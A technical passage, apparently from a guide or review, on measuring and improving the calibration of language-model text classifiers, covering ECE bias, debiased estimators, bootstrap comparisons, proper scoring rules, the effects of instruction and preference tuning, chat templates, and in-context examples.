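Take 500 predictions with confidences very close to 0.8, of which each has exactly an 80% chance of being right. Calibration is perfect. Ten equal-size bins hold 50 predictions each, and although 40 of the 50 should be right on average, a particular bin may have 36 or 43. The standard deviation of a bin's accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 0.057. ECE takes the absolute value of each deviation, so bins that are too high don't offset bins that are too low. For a roughly normal distribution the average absolute deviation is 0.8 standard deviations:

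expected ECE ≈ 0.8 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.045

A perfectly calibrated classifier would thus have an ECE of about 0.045. With 15 bins, the ECE would be about 0.055, since each bin holds fewer predictions. Reducing it to 0.014 with ten bins would take 5,000 predictions, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of predictions in each bin.

The same reasoning applies to the 100 predictions in the first example. A perfectly calibrated classifier with those confidences would have an average ECE of 0.049 across samples of 100 texts, only slightly below the observed 0.060.

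Chance inflates a low calibration error more than a high one. If the true gap in every bin were 0.20, deviations of 0.057 would almost never change its sign, so they would largely average out and the measured ECE would be close to 0.20. Roelofs and colleagues found this pattern in simulations, where the bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models. Small test sets therefore understate the advantage of a good classifier over a bad one. The bias can also lead to the wrong choice of correction method. Roelofs and colleagues used different estimators to choose among three methods for each of ten image classifiers. Choices based on standard ECE matched those based on their best estimate of the true error for three of the ten classifiers. The match rose to seven with a less biased estimator, which uses equal-size bins and keeps adding them as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next.

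### Estimators that reduce the bias

Debiased estimators subtract an estimate of the amount that chance has added. Kumar and colleagues estimate this amount for ECE by simulation. They draw an artificial accuracy for each bin from a normal distribution centred on the bin's observed accuracy, with a spread based on the number of predictions in the bin, and then recompute ECE. They repeat this many times, and the average increase over the original ECE is their estimate of the bias. For the 100 predictions above, the simulated values average 0.079, which is 0.019 more than the original 0.060, so the corrected ECE is 0.041.

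In tests on two image datasets, the corrected values were much closer to the truth, especially with few predictions or many bins. But the method is a heuristic, as its inventors say, and it doesn't remove all of the bias, because it starts from observed accuracies that already contain chance deviations. For the perfectly calibrated classifier with ten bins of 50, it would remove only about 0.019 of the spurious 0.045 on average. The correction is cleaner for squared gaps, where a formula gives the noise in each bin: accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / (n_m − 1).

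Smooth ECE estimates the accuracy at each confidence without bins, using a weighted average in which nearby predictions count most. Predictions at 0.899 and 0.901 are therefore no longer separated by a bin edge at 0.9. The width of the neighbourhood replaces the number of bins, and the method chooses it automatically.

Berta and colleagues' estimator, V-ECE, uses one part of the test set to learn whether confidence is too high or too low at each level. On the rest, it averages the outcome (1 for a right label, 0 for a wrong one) minus the confidence, reversing the sign wherever it has learned that confidence is too high. Because the two parts contain different texts, chance deviations cancel in the average. On average, the estimate is no higher than the true error, and it falls short only where V-ECE has learned the wrong direction, which happens mostly where the gap between confidence and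 accuracy is small.

Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators on 176 two-label classifiers of tabular data, using simulated outcomes so that the true error was known. Most estimators that learn and measure on the same predictions overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of V-ECE. However, ordinary ECE with 15 equal-size bins had a typical distance from the true error that was statistically indistinguishable from that of the standard V-ECE. Estimators that use the same predictions for both steps were also better at ranking the eight models on each dataset. The test sets had 915 to 10,177 predictions, and many of the classifiers were well calibrated. For a language-model classifier with a test set of that size, equal-size bins seem a reasonable default.

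*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a proof that any estimator of the squared calibration error can be badly wrong for some distribution of the data, however large the sample. This is because accuracy could jump up and down between one confidence and the next, too quickly for any finite sample to show. In practice it probably changes more smoothly. The paper's own estimator needs no bins. It sorts predictions by confidence, multiplies the error (outcome minus confidence) of each by that of its neighbour, and averages the products. If the classifier is calibrated, the errors of two neighbours are unrelated, so the products average to zero and chance does not push the result upwards.

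### Comparing two setups

Someone who compares, say, a zero-shot classifier with a fine-tuned one wants to know whether the difference between their ECEs could be due to chance. Papers often give two values without any measure of uncertainty. The bootstrap supplies one, and it needs no further data:

1. From the n test texts, draw n at random with replacement, so that some texts appear twice and others not at all.
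2. Keep both classifiers' predictions for every text drawn, and compute each classifier's ECE on this sample.
3. Record the difference between the two ECEs.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the differences is an approximate 95% confidence interval.

Both classifiers must get the same texts in each draw. Suppose two classifiers are each right on 80% of 500 texts and overconfident in every bin, with little variation in their confidences. Each ECE then has a standard deviation of about 0.018, mostly from chance variation in accuracy. If the classifiers' errors were unrelated, the difference between the ECEs would have a standard deviation of 0.025, and an observed difference of 0.03 could easily arise by chance. But the classifiers probably fail on many of the same texts. If one is right and the other wrong on only 10% of the texts, the standard deviation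 of the difference is about 0.014.

The bootstrap measures random variation but not bias. Resampling adds further noise, so bootstrapped ECEs tend to be higher than the original. Much of the bias cancels in the difference between two similar classifiers, but less cancels when only one is well calibrated, so a debiased estimator is safer in step 2. Resampling texts also does not capture variation between fine-tuning runs or between sets of prompt examples. Measuring that variation requires repeated runs.

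An evaluator can test whether a single ECE is compatible with perfect calibration by keeping the confidences and simulating new outcomes, where each prediction's probability of being correct equals its confidence. Repeating this shows which ECEs chance alone would produce if the classifier were perfectly calibrated. Lane describes a more general form, consistency resampling, which draws the outcomes from an estimated relation between confidence and accuracy.

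### Two checks on published values

A reader can test a published top-label ECE without the predictions, using two calculations that need only the accuracy and the number of labels.

An ECE above 1 − accuracy means that at least one bin is underconfident. If no bin is underconfident, every gap is confidence minus accuracy, and the weighted gaps add up to mean confidence minus overall accuracy. Mean confidence can't exceed 1, so ECE can't exceed 1 − accuracy. In Cook and Song's comparison, setting every confidence to 1 gave an ECE of 0.276 at an accuracy of 0.724, which is exactly this limit.

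The argument also gives a minimum for the underconfidence. Let O be the part of ECE that comes from overconfident bins and U the part from underconfident ones. Then O + U = ECE, and O − U = mean confidence − accuracy. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

U = (ECE − mean confidence + accuracy) / 2 ≥ (ECE − (1 − accuracy)) / 2

For the 100 predictions, U is (0.060 − 0.81 + 0.77) / 2 = 0.010, as before. If a paper reports an accuracy of 0.90 and an ECE of 0.16, at least 0.03 of that ECE must come from underconfidence, so it would be wrong to describe the classifier as simply overconfident.

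The other check gives an absolute upper limit. Suppose the probabilities of K labels sum to one and the classifier predicts the most probable label, so that confidence is at least 1/K. Averaging within a bin can only shrink differences, so ECE is at most the average distance between confidence and outcome over single predictions. For a right label this distance is 1 minus the confidence, and so at most 1 − 1/K. For a wrong label it is at most 1. With accuracy A,

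ECE ≤ A × (1 − 1/K) + (1 − A) × 1 = 1 − A/K

A classifier reaches the highest possible expected calibration error for its accuracy when it has the lowest possible confidence in every correct prediction and complete confidence in every wrong one. If the confidences are probabilities rescaled to sum to 1 over K labels, the lowest possible confidence is 1/K. With two labels and an accuracy of 0.8, the limit is then 0.60. A higher published value would mean that the confidences were not rescaled this way or that the paper contains an error. Raw probabilities can be lower than 1/K, so their limit is 1. The check rules out few values when there are many labels. For 77 labels and an accuracy of 0.75, the limit is 0.99.

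Both checks also work for averages over several runs or datasets, but the upper limit requires that they all have the same number of labels. If the average ECE exceeds 1 minus the average accuracy, at least one run must have underconfident bins.

### Indiscriminate miscalibration

As the earlier example of classifier A showed, a classifier that gives every text the same confidence can have an ECE of zero. ECE also doesn't detect a lack of discrimination when calibration is poor. In *Calibrate to Discriminate* (2024), Cheng, Wang and colleagues at Meta named one such pattern indiscriminate miscalibration, in which confidence varies from text to text but right and wrong predictions get about the same confidence.

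Two invented classifiers, each with 100 predictions, an accuracy of 0.60 and an ECE of 0.20, show why it matters.

| Classifier | Confidence and accuracy, first 50 | Confidence and accuracy, other 50 | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Overconfident | 0.98, 0.78 | 0.62, 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

Lowering each confidence by 0.20 would remove the overconfident classifier's calibration error. For the indiscriminate classifier, only giving every prediction a confidence of 0.60 would remove the error.

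Cheng and colleagues tested five chat models from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five classification tasks such as identifying news topics and hate speech. Each test used up to 500 texts. The averaged reliability diagrams were nearly flat both with no examples in the prompt and with ten, meaning that accuracy was similar at high and low confidence. Accuracy was sometimes higher where confidence was lower.

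They measured the pattern with the macro-average calibration error (MacroCE), which earlier work had introduced. It computes the average distance between confidence and outcome separately for right and wrong predictions, then takes the mean of the two, which works out as

MacroCE = ½ − ½ × (mean confidence when right − mean confidence when wrong)

MacroCE equals 0.5 whenever mean confidence is the same for correct and incorrect predictions, whatever that mean is, so it measures discrimination more than calibration. The 100 predictions from the start of this section have a MacroCE of 0.45, and only aligning confidence with accuracy would not bring it near zero. Because MacroCE compares only means, Cheng and colleagues added a measure of how far the two full distributions of confidence differ.

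Their explanation was that a model not trained on a task assesses each text in isolation, so its probabilities are not comparable between texts. They therefore added other unlabelled texts to the prompt and asked the model to classify them all together, which made its confidence more informative and improved the labels. For the smallest model without labelled examples, the average F1 score (a measure of label quality that combines missed cases and false alarms) rose from 0.37 to 0.56. The improvement fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the added texts may also have helped the model recognise the kind of task.

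Later results suggest that zero-shot classifiers do not generally produce flat reliability diagrams. A flat diagram implies an AUROC near 0.5, but in Cook and Song's 2026 study, methods based on token probabilities averaged at least 0.74. The studies used different models, datasets and prompts, so it is unclear which accounts for the difference.

### Proper scoring rules

Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, argue that the quality of a classifier's probabilities should be judged with proper scoring rules, and that calibration measures should play no part. A scoring rule gives each prediction a penalty based on the stated probabilities and the true label. It is proper if stating the true probabilities gives the lowest expected penalty.

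The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome, has this property. If a label has a chance q of being right and the classifier states a confidence c, the expected penalty is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (c − q)² measures miscalibration and is zero only if c = q. The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the stated confidence, and it is small when the classifier can separate predictions that are almost certainly right from those that are almost certainly wrong. So the Brier score combines calibration with discrimination, whereas ECE measures only calibration.

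The 100 predictions have a Brier score of 0.1675, of which miscalibration contributes 0.0037. A classifier that gave all of them a confidence of 0.77 would have an ECE of zero but a worse Brier score, 0.1771, because its confidence would carry no information about which predictions are correct.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL), also known as cross-entropy, is the average of −log(probability of the true label). With two labels, the informative classifier also has the better (lower) NLL, at 0.523 against 0.539. NLL penalises confident errors much more severely than the Brier score does. The loss is 4.6 when the true label has a probability of 0.01 and 9.2 when it has a probability of 0.0001, and a single true label with a probability of zero makes the average infinite.

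Ferrer and Ramos object in particular to reporting ECE next to accuracy. If one classifier has a lower ECE and another a higher accuracy, those two metrics don't show which has the better probabilities, whereas a proper score does. They argue that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for probabilities to be useful, because a slightly miscalibrated classifier with good discrimination can lead to better decisions than a perfectly calibrated one with none. They would measure calibration only during development, to find out whether a correction is worthwhile. For that purpose they prefer what they call calibration loss to ECE. Calibration loss is the amount by which a proper score improves after the correction.

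Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026) follow this advice for text classifiers in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*. They judge probabilities by cross-entropy and report ECE only in an appendix. As a warning, they cite earlier experiments on factual questions, in which the new methods had the best ECE but the unmodified probabilities had the best Brier score. The methods had improved calibration but worsened discrimination, so choosing by ECE would have meant choosing the worse probabilities.

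The case is strong, but it holds only for scores that cover all the labels. Many studies, including Cook and Song's, compute the Brier score from the top label alone. This works for comparing confidence methods that produce the same labels, but it can mislead when accuracy differs. Suppose a classifier guesses at random among 77 labels and states a confidence of 1/77. It is perfectly calibrated, and its top-label Brier score of 0.013 looks almost perfect. Another classifier is right 75% of the time with a confidence of 0.75 and scores 0.19. Summing the squared differences over all 77 labels ranks the two correctly, with 0.99 for the guesser and 0.44 for the other if it spreads its remaining probability evenly. NLL also avoids the problem because it uses the probability of the true label.

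Proper scores are also hard to interpret on their own, since an NLL of 0.5 may be poor on an easy dataset and excellent on a difficult one. Ferrer and Ramos divide the score by that of a classifier that ignores the text and always uses the label frequencies as its predicted probabilities. A result above 1 means the model's probabilities are worse than this trivial classifier's.

ECE still has some advantages. It is measured in percentage points, and a reader who also has the signed gap can tell how far confidence should move and in which direction. It also isolates the part of the error that a simple correction can remove, whereas a high NLL may only mean that the texts are ambiguous. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense accept the limits of ECE but want every benchmark to report some measure of calibration alongside its main score. They found no calibration results in the public reports on recent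 models from nine families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Neither kind of average is enough for a gate like the shop's. In the example of 100 predictions, ECE is 0.060, but a shop with a threshold of 0.9 needs to know how many of the 50 messages above it are mislabelled. Their confidence of 0.95 implies two or three wrong labels, but there are six. The shop can measure this directly by counting the errors above the threshold in a labelled sample, and the count stays valid until the messages or the model change.

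## Zero-shot classifiers and the effect of instruction tuning

Most zero-shot classifiers run on instruction-tuned models, which developers have often also trained to give the answers that people prefer. A base model has only learned to predict the next token in text. There is a good theoretical reason to expect calibrated confidence from a base model, but not from a model that has had preference training. The measurements are less clear, and two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other.

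### Why next-token training favours calibration

Next-token training adjusts a model's weights to lower the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the training text. If the model is miscalibrated, correcting its confidence would lower the NLL further. Suppose a model chooses between two labels with confidence 0.70 on a large group of texts, but only 60% of its choices are right. Its average NLL on the group is −(0.6 × ln 0.70 + 0.4 × ln 0.30) = 0.696. Lowering the confidence to 0.60 without changing anything else would reduce the NLL to 0.673.

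The same argument works for any confidence c and accuracy a. Multiply the probability of the chosen label by e^τ and rescale so that the probabilities again sum to one. The average NLL then changes by

ln(1 − c + c·e^τ) − a·τ

This expression has slope c − a at τ = 0 and curves upwards everywhere, so leaving the probabilities alone is best only if c = a. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove a general version, that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind, chosen separately for each level of confidence, lowers its loss.

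Applying this to real models requires two more assumptions, which have only partial proofs. The first is that training on text has already found any improvement the network can easily learn. The second is that the adjustment is easy to learn. For a one-token label it probably is, because the model only has to shift probability between possible next tokens. For a longer answer, the model has to adjust the first token's probability according to the answer it is likely to reach, so the network must have that information before it generates anything.

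The experiments fit the theory well. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using open-ended questions about mathematics and general knowledge. They drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped answers with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

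Base models broke the pattern on mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step before answering, and were underconfident. On school mathematics, their most frequent answer was almost always right, even when only a modest share of the 50 samples gave it. The theory allows for this exception because a model that has yet to work out a solution contains little information about its final answer.

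This evidence is encouraging for text classification but indirect. The prompts contained five worked examples, so the setup was not zero-shot, and the questions had no fixed list of answers. The theory also requires the test data to resemble the training data. Trivia questions probably meet that condition, but a prompt that gives an instruction and then a bank's own list of 77 request types may not.

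### What preference training changes

Preference training replaces the next-token loss with a different goal, such as a reward for responses that people rate highly. A reward need not favour honest probabilities. Suppose one label is right 60% of the time and the other 40%, and the model earns 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. If it produces the first label with probability p, its expected reward is

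0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

This is highest at p = 1, where the model is overconfident by 40 percentage points. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving far from its starting point, so real training stops short of p = 1.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites two other explanations from earlier work. The reward model may favour confident-sounding responses whether or not they are right. Optimising for preferences may also concentrate probability on one answer at the expense of others that could be correct.

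Instruction tuning in the narrow sense still uses the next-token loss, applied to example instructions and responses. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues therefore gives no reason to expect it to harm calibration, at least on texts like those examples. They tested this on three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1; zephyr-7b-sft-full, which had only instruction tuning; and zephyr-7b-dpo-full, which was then also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The DPO model was markedly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

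The comparison covers only one model lineage at one size, so it is weak evidence for a general rule, but it separates two kinds of training that most studies combine. Developers often apply both before releasing an "instruct" model, so comparing a base model with its instruct version usually measures their combined effect. Below, "tuned" refers to a released instruct model, whatever mix of training produced it.

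### Two studies that disagree

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions from 57 subjects. Tuning raised mean accuracy from 68.1% to 71.8% but roughly tripled mean ECE, from 0.062 to 0.193. They report these increases as 3.7% and 13.1%, but both figures are percentage points.

Ganesh and colleagues reached a different conclusion in their study of 41 open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters. They measured calibration on MASSIVE, a set of requests to a voice assistant with 60 possible labels, such as "alarm query". Across eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, ECE rose after tuning in five and fell in three. The mean rose only slightly, from 0.209 to 0.211.

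The table shows all 14 pairs. The MMLU figures for tuned models come from prompts without a chat template, so that the base and tuned models received the same prompt.

| Task | Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.066 | 0.118 |
| MMLU | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.057 | 0.080 |
| MMLU | Qwen3 4B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.043 | 0.240 |
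| MMLU | Qwen3 30B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.113 |
| MMLU | Gemma 3 4B | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.062 | 0.384 |
| MMLU | Gemma 3 27B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.103 | 0.223 |
| MASSIVE | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.074 | 0.124 |
| MASSIVE | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.098 | 0.207 |
| MASSIVE | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.220 | 0.085 |
| MASSIVE | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.173 | 0.066 |
| MASSIVE | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.157 | 0.179 |
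| MASSIVE | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.380 | 0.448 |
| MASSIVE | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.396 | 0.329 |
| MASSIVE | Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.171 | 0.249 |

Llama 3.1 8B appears in both studies. Tuning worsened its calibration on MMLU and improved it on MASSIVE, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference between the studies' results.

The way confidence was measured is a more likely explanation. On MMLU, confidence was the probability of a single option letter. On MASSIVE, the model wrote its answer freely, and confidence was the product of the probabilities of its tokens, without rescaling over the 60 labels. A base model may assign much of its probability to other continuations, such as a synonym or different formatting, which lowers this product even when the label is right. Instruction tuning makes a bare label more probable and so tends to raise the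 product. That would improve calibration where confidence was too low and worsen it where confidence was too high.

The base version of Llama 3.1 8B shows direct evidence of low confidence. Its ECE on MASSIVE is 0.396 and its error rate is 31.2%, and an ECE above the error rate always means some underconfidence. None of the other seven base models has an ECE above its error rate, so low confidence remains a conjecture for them.

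Sample size also matters, though it probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Ganesh and colleagues used 500 requests. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't give their number of questions, but 15 of their 18 published accuracies are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests 285 questions, or five from each of the 57 subjects. With so few questions, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.05 by chance, so the base models' 0.062 is close to the lowest value one could expect. Chance could explain the increase of 0.022 for Llama 3.1 70B and the same increase for Llama 3.2 1B on MASSIVE, but it is unlikely to explain increases of 0.1 to 0.3 on MMLU or the three improvements on MASSIVE, which range from 0.067 to 0.135.

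Like Ganesh and colleagues, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues appear to report ordinary top-label values for ECE and the Brier score, although they describe computing both metrics over the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one. For the tuned Gemma 3 4B with its chat template, they report a Brier score of 0.416 at an accuracy of 0.58. At that accuracy, the score could not exceed 0.36 if it were averaged over four options whose probabilities sum to at most one.

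A third study supports the idea that the form of the answer matters. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, compared 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 1 to 13 billion weights, mainly on about 420 general-knowledge questions. They put two examples in the prompt and computed many measures of uncertainty from the same output, such as the probability of the chosen option and the entropy (spread) of the most probable tokens. After tuning, calibration was significantly worse on many measures when the models chose from four options, but better on some measures when they answered the same questions in their own words.

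Calibration also varied by measure. The probability of the chosen option was well calibrated for most models but very poorly calibrated for the tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. Every model had an ECE of roughly 0.1 or less on at least one measure. However, Moore and colleagues tried so many measures that some low values would probably have occurred by chance, and an entropy is not a probability of being correct.

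A classifier that reads the probabilities of option letters will probably be more overconfident on a tuned model than on its base version. For a classifier that writes its label freely, tuning can increase or reduce overconfidence. Using the base model instead can lower accuracy, because tuning raised accuracy in all six MMLU pairs, though in only four of the eight on MASSIVE.

### Chat templates

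A tuned model usually receives its input through a chat template, a set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply. On MMLU, adding the template to the tuned models raised mean ECE from 0.193 to 0.220 and accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. The increase in ECE is about a fifth of the increase from tuning. It ranged from 0.002 to 0.049 across the six models, and with 285 questions, most of these individual changes could be due to chance. But ECE rose for every model, and if the template had no effect, the probability of all six changes being in the same direction would be 1 in 32.

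The template had a larger effect when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models how confident they were in an answer. They presented each of the four options as the answer, either in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message. The models gave higher confidence to answers that appeared as their own, a tendency the paper calls ownership bias.

| Way of asking | Mean ECE, answer in model's reply | Mean ECE, answer in user's message |
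|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Stated percentage | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Seven-step verbal scale | 0.501 | 0.240 |

GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, with an ECE 0.08 to 0.11 higher for answers in its own reply. The advice is to copy the model's label into a new user message before asking for a confidence.

It is uncertain how much a text classifier would benefit. The models rated all four options for each question, so only a quarter of the rated answers were right, yet the four confidences added up to between 198% and 315% on average when the answers appeared as the model's own. Anything that lowered confidence would therefore have lowered ECE. A classifier that rates only its chosen label has much higher accuracy, so it has less to gain. The two prompts also differed in wording ("your answer" versus "the answer"). On open-ended questions, where the model rated a single answer,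 ECE was still between 0.06 and 0.18 lower on average when the answer came from the user, depending on the dataset and the way of asking.

### Jev, a classifier built to return probabilities

If ordinary preference training rewards overconfidence, one alternative is to reward calibration directly. In principle, reinforcement learning can do this with a reward based on a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) propose a form of reinforcement learning that takes calibration into account in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*.

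TypeSafe AI announced a commercial model of this kind, Jev, on September 15, 2026. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, a conference site's profile of the company, calls Jev's training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. A request contains some data and one or more questions, and Jev returns probabilities rather than text. These can be for up to 255 options, for the levels of a rating scale, or for "yes". Jev's size, architecture and training data are not public.

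Later that month, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) tested Jev zero-shot on 37 public datasets in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*. They work at the University of Bonn, the Lamarr Institute and Fraunhofer IAIS, and one of them also works at Accura AI Labs, but none lists an affiliation with TypeSafe. They wrote one prompt template per dataset, tried each on 20 examples from a training or validation split, and then left the templates unchanged for 346,009 requests.

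For comparison, two instruction-tuned open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B, received the same requests. Each request was a chat prompt with a short code for each option, and the models had to answer without reasoning. Their confidence was the probability of the chosen code, rescaled over the permitted codes. The rescaling made little difference because the median total probability of the permitted codes was already 0.997 for Qwen and 1.000 for Gemma. At least in this setup, rescaling can't explain Gemma's overconfidence.

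| Dataset | Labels | Accuracy, Jev | Accuracy, Qwen | Accuracy, Gemma | ECE, Jev | ECE, Qwen | ECE, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2 | 0.964 | 0.954 | 0.952 | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.042 |
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 0.885 | 0.867 | 0.862 | 0.077 | 0.081 | 0.122 |
| CLINC150 (assistant requests) | 151 | 0.895 | 0.888 | 0.683 | 0.025 | 0.037 | 0.243 |
| Banking77 (bank requests) | 77 | 0.797 | 0.774 | 0.670 | 0.087 | 0.094 | 0.267 |
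| SIB-200 (topics, 205 language varieties) | 7 | 0.815 | 0.800 | 0.761 | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.177 |
| Financial PhraseBank (sentiment) | 3 | 0.730 | 0.677 | 0.652 | 0.138 | 0.150 | 0.326 |
| Emotion (tweets) | 6 | 0.585 | 0.571 | 0.569 | 0.279 | 0.249 | 0.401 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4 | 0.918 | 0.817 | 0.674 | 0.025 | 0.045 | 0.241 |

Jev is better calibrated than Qwen when answers are pooled, but the two are nearly equal when each dataset has the same weight. Pooling all 279,925 answers from the 22 datasets with a list of options gives an ECE of 0.028 for Jev, 0.063 for Qwen and 0.208 for Gemma. Three large datasets supply 63% of those answers, and Jev is much better calibrated than Qwen on the largest, a reading test in 122 language varieties. Averaging ECE with equal weight over the 33 datasets for which it is available gives 0.074 for Jev, 0.075 for Qwen and 0.184 for Gemma. A general-purpose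 tuned model can therefore match the average calibration of a purpose-built one.

Qwen's result also limits what one can conclude from the six pairs on MMLU. With a chat prompt, Qwen3 30B had an ECE of 0.137 on MMLU, while the newer Qwen3.8-27B had 0.045 at a similar accuracy. The cause of the improvement is unclear because the two studies used different prompts and numbers of questions, and Deußer and colleagues did not test a base version. But a tuned model with a chat template evidently need not be badly calibrated.

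Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets, meaning that its mean confidence exceeded its accuracy. Its ECE was highest where its accuracy was lowest. The worst case was Emotion, whose labels come from hashtags and are noisy, so some of the apparent overconfidence there may come from wrong labels.

Results were different for yes-or-no questions, where Deußer and colleagues compared the probability of "yes" with how often "yes" was right. Over eight datasets with one such question per text, Jev's average probability of "yes" was 0.465, and "yes" was right 51.8% of the time. When a request asked a separate yes-or-no question about each of many labels, the average was 0.209, although only 4.1% of the labels applied. When probabilities are miscalibrated, a threshold of 0.5 can work badly even if the ranking is good. In a small test of 116 prompts, some of which tried to hijack a model with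 hidden instructions, Jev separated attacks from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.982 but caught only half of the attacks at a threshold of 0.5.

Jev's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones well when it chose from a list of options. On Banking77, its accuracy was 79.7% over all requests and 96.3% on the half with the highest confidence. Qwen reached 94.5% on its most confident half. Gemma's confidence was less useful on ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult questions about whether one text follows from another. Its accuracy there was only 63.2% on its most confident half.

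Good calibration on these datasets may not carry over to new ones. Jev answered 94.3% of MMLU's calculation-heavy questions correctly, compared with 91.3% of the rest, although it does no intermediate reasoning and TypeSafe lists arithmetic among its weaknesses. Both open-weight models were less accurate on the calculation-heavy questions than on the rest. Reordering the options left Jev's accuracy unchanged, so it had not simply memorised the positions of the answers, but it could still have memorised the questions with their answers. Deußer and colleagues consider exposure to MMLU during training the most plausible explanation.

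Jev also chose actions in text-based games, where its calibration was much worse. In simulated household tasks, its mean confidence was 0.43, but it chose the same action as the reference player only 17.9% of the time. This gap somewhat overstates the miscalibration, because another action may have been equally good. Blackjack has a known best move, and there Jev was underconfident when it was unsure. Of its decisions with confidence below 0.6, 72.7% were right. Qwen was better calibrated at blackjack, with an ECE of 0.037 against Jev's 0.101, though it chose the best move less often.

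## In-context classifiers and the number of examples

Adding labelled examples to a prompt usually makes a classifier more accurate, but it does not reliably improve calibration. The examples affect the label probabilities in several ways, some of which can raise confidence and others lower it.

### What examples do to the probabilities

The model learns from examples what form the answer should take. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect with LLaMA-30B, a base model, on AGNews, which sorts news articles into four topics. With no examples, the model gave its chosen label an average probability of 0.214. One example raised this to 0.821 and reduced the entropy of the next-token probabilities from 3.92 to 0.65. Assuming natural logarithms, these entropies are equivalent to choosing among about 50 and about two equally likely tokens, respectively.

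A single example shows only one of the four topics, so most of this change probably comes from learning that a topic name should follow, rather than from learning how the topics differ. Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, observe that once a prompt contains examples, the probabilities of the permitted labels tend to sum to nearly 1. Raw and rescaled confidences are then almost equal. Without examples they can differ widely, so a comparison between zero-shot and in-context classifiers may depend heavily on whether it uses raw or rescaled confidences.

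Examples also change how the model weighs one label against another. Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, describe this with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two labels' probabilities:

correct log-odds = model's log-odds + class-conditional shift + label marginal shift

The label marginal shift corrects for a prompt that makes a label seem more or less common than it is, and it is the same for every text that follows the same examples. The class-conditional shift varies from text to text and corrects errors in the model's estimate of how strongly the text supports each label. More examples can reduce these text-specific errors by teaching the model the task, but an unbalanced set of examples adds to the error in how common each label seems.

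Even without any such bias, a classifier can become more accurate without becoming better calibrated. *In-context classification* (2026) analyses a simplified language model whose behaviour can be calculated exactly. In this model, a longer prompt always lowers the error rate because it removes noise from the log-odds. But calibration also depends on the scale of the log-odds, which can be wrong even when there is little noise. Suppose a model's log-odds are always half of what they should be. The model still picks the best possible label every time, but it is underconfident. It gives a text that is positive with probability 0.95 a confidence of only 0.81.

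### Biases from the choice and order of examples

Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 can strongly favour labels that are frequent in the prompt or appear near its end. With four film reviews as examples, changing only their order moved the accuracy of a small GPT-3 model from 54.3% to 93.4%. When three positive reviews came first and one negative review came last, the model labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews Negative. On DBPedia, which has 14 topics, going from no examples to one lowered average accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%, and the model often just repeated that example's label.

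This kind of bias makes confidence too high for one label and too low for the other. For one prompt tested, the best rule was to choose Positive only when the model gave it a probability above 0.68. If the model is otherwise calibrated, dividing its odds of Positive by 0.68/0.32 gives the correct odds.

| Model's probability of Positive | Label and confidence | Correct probability of that label |
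|---|---|---|
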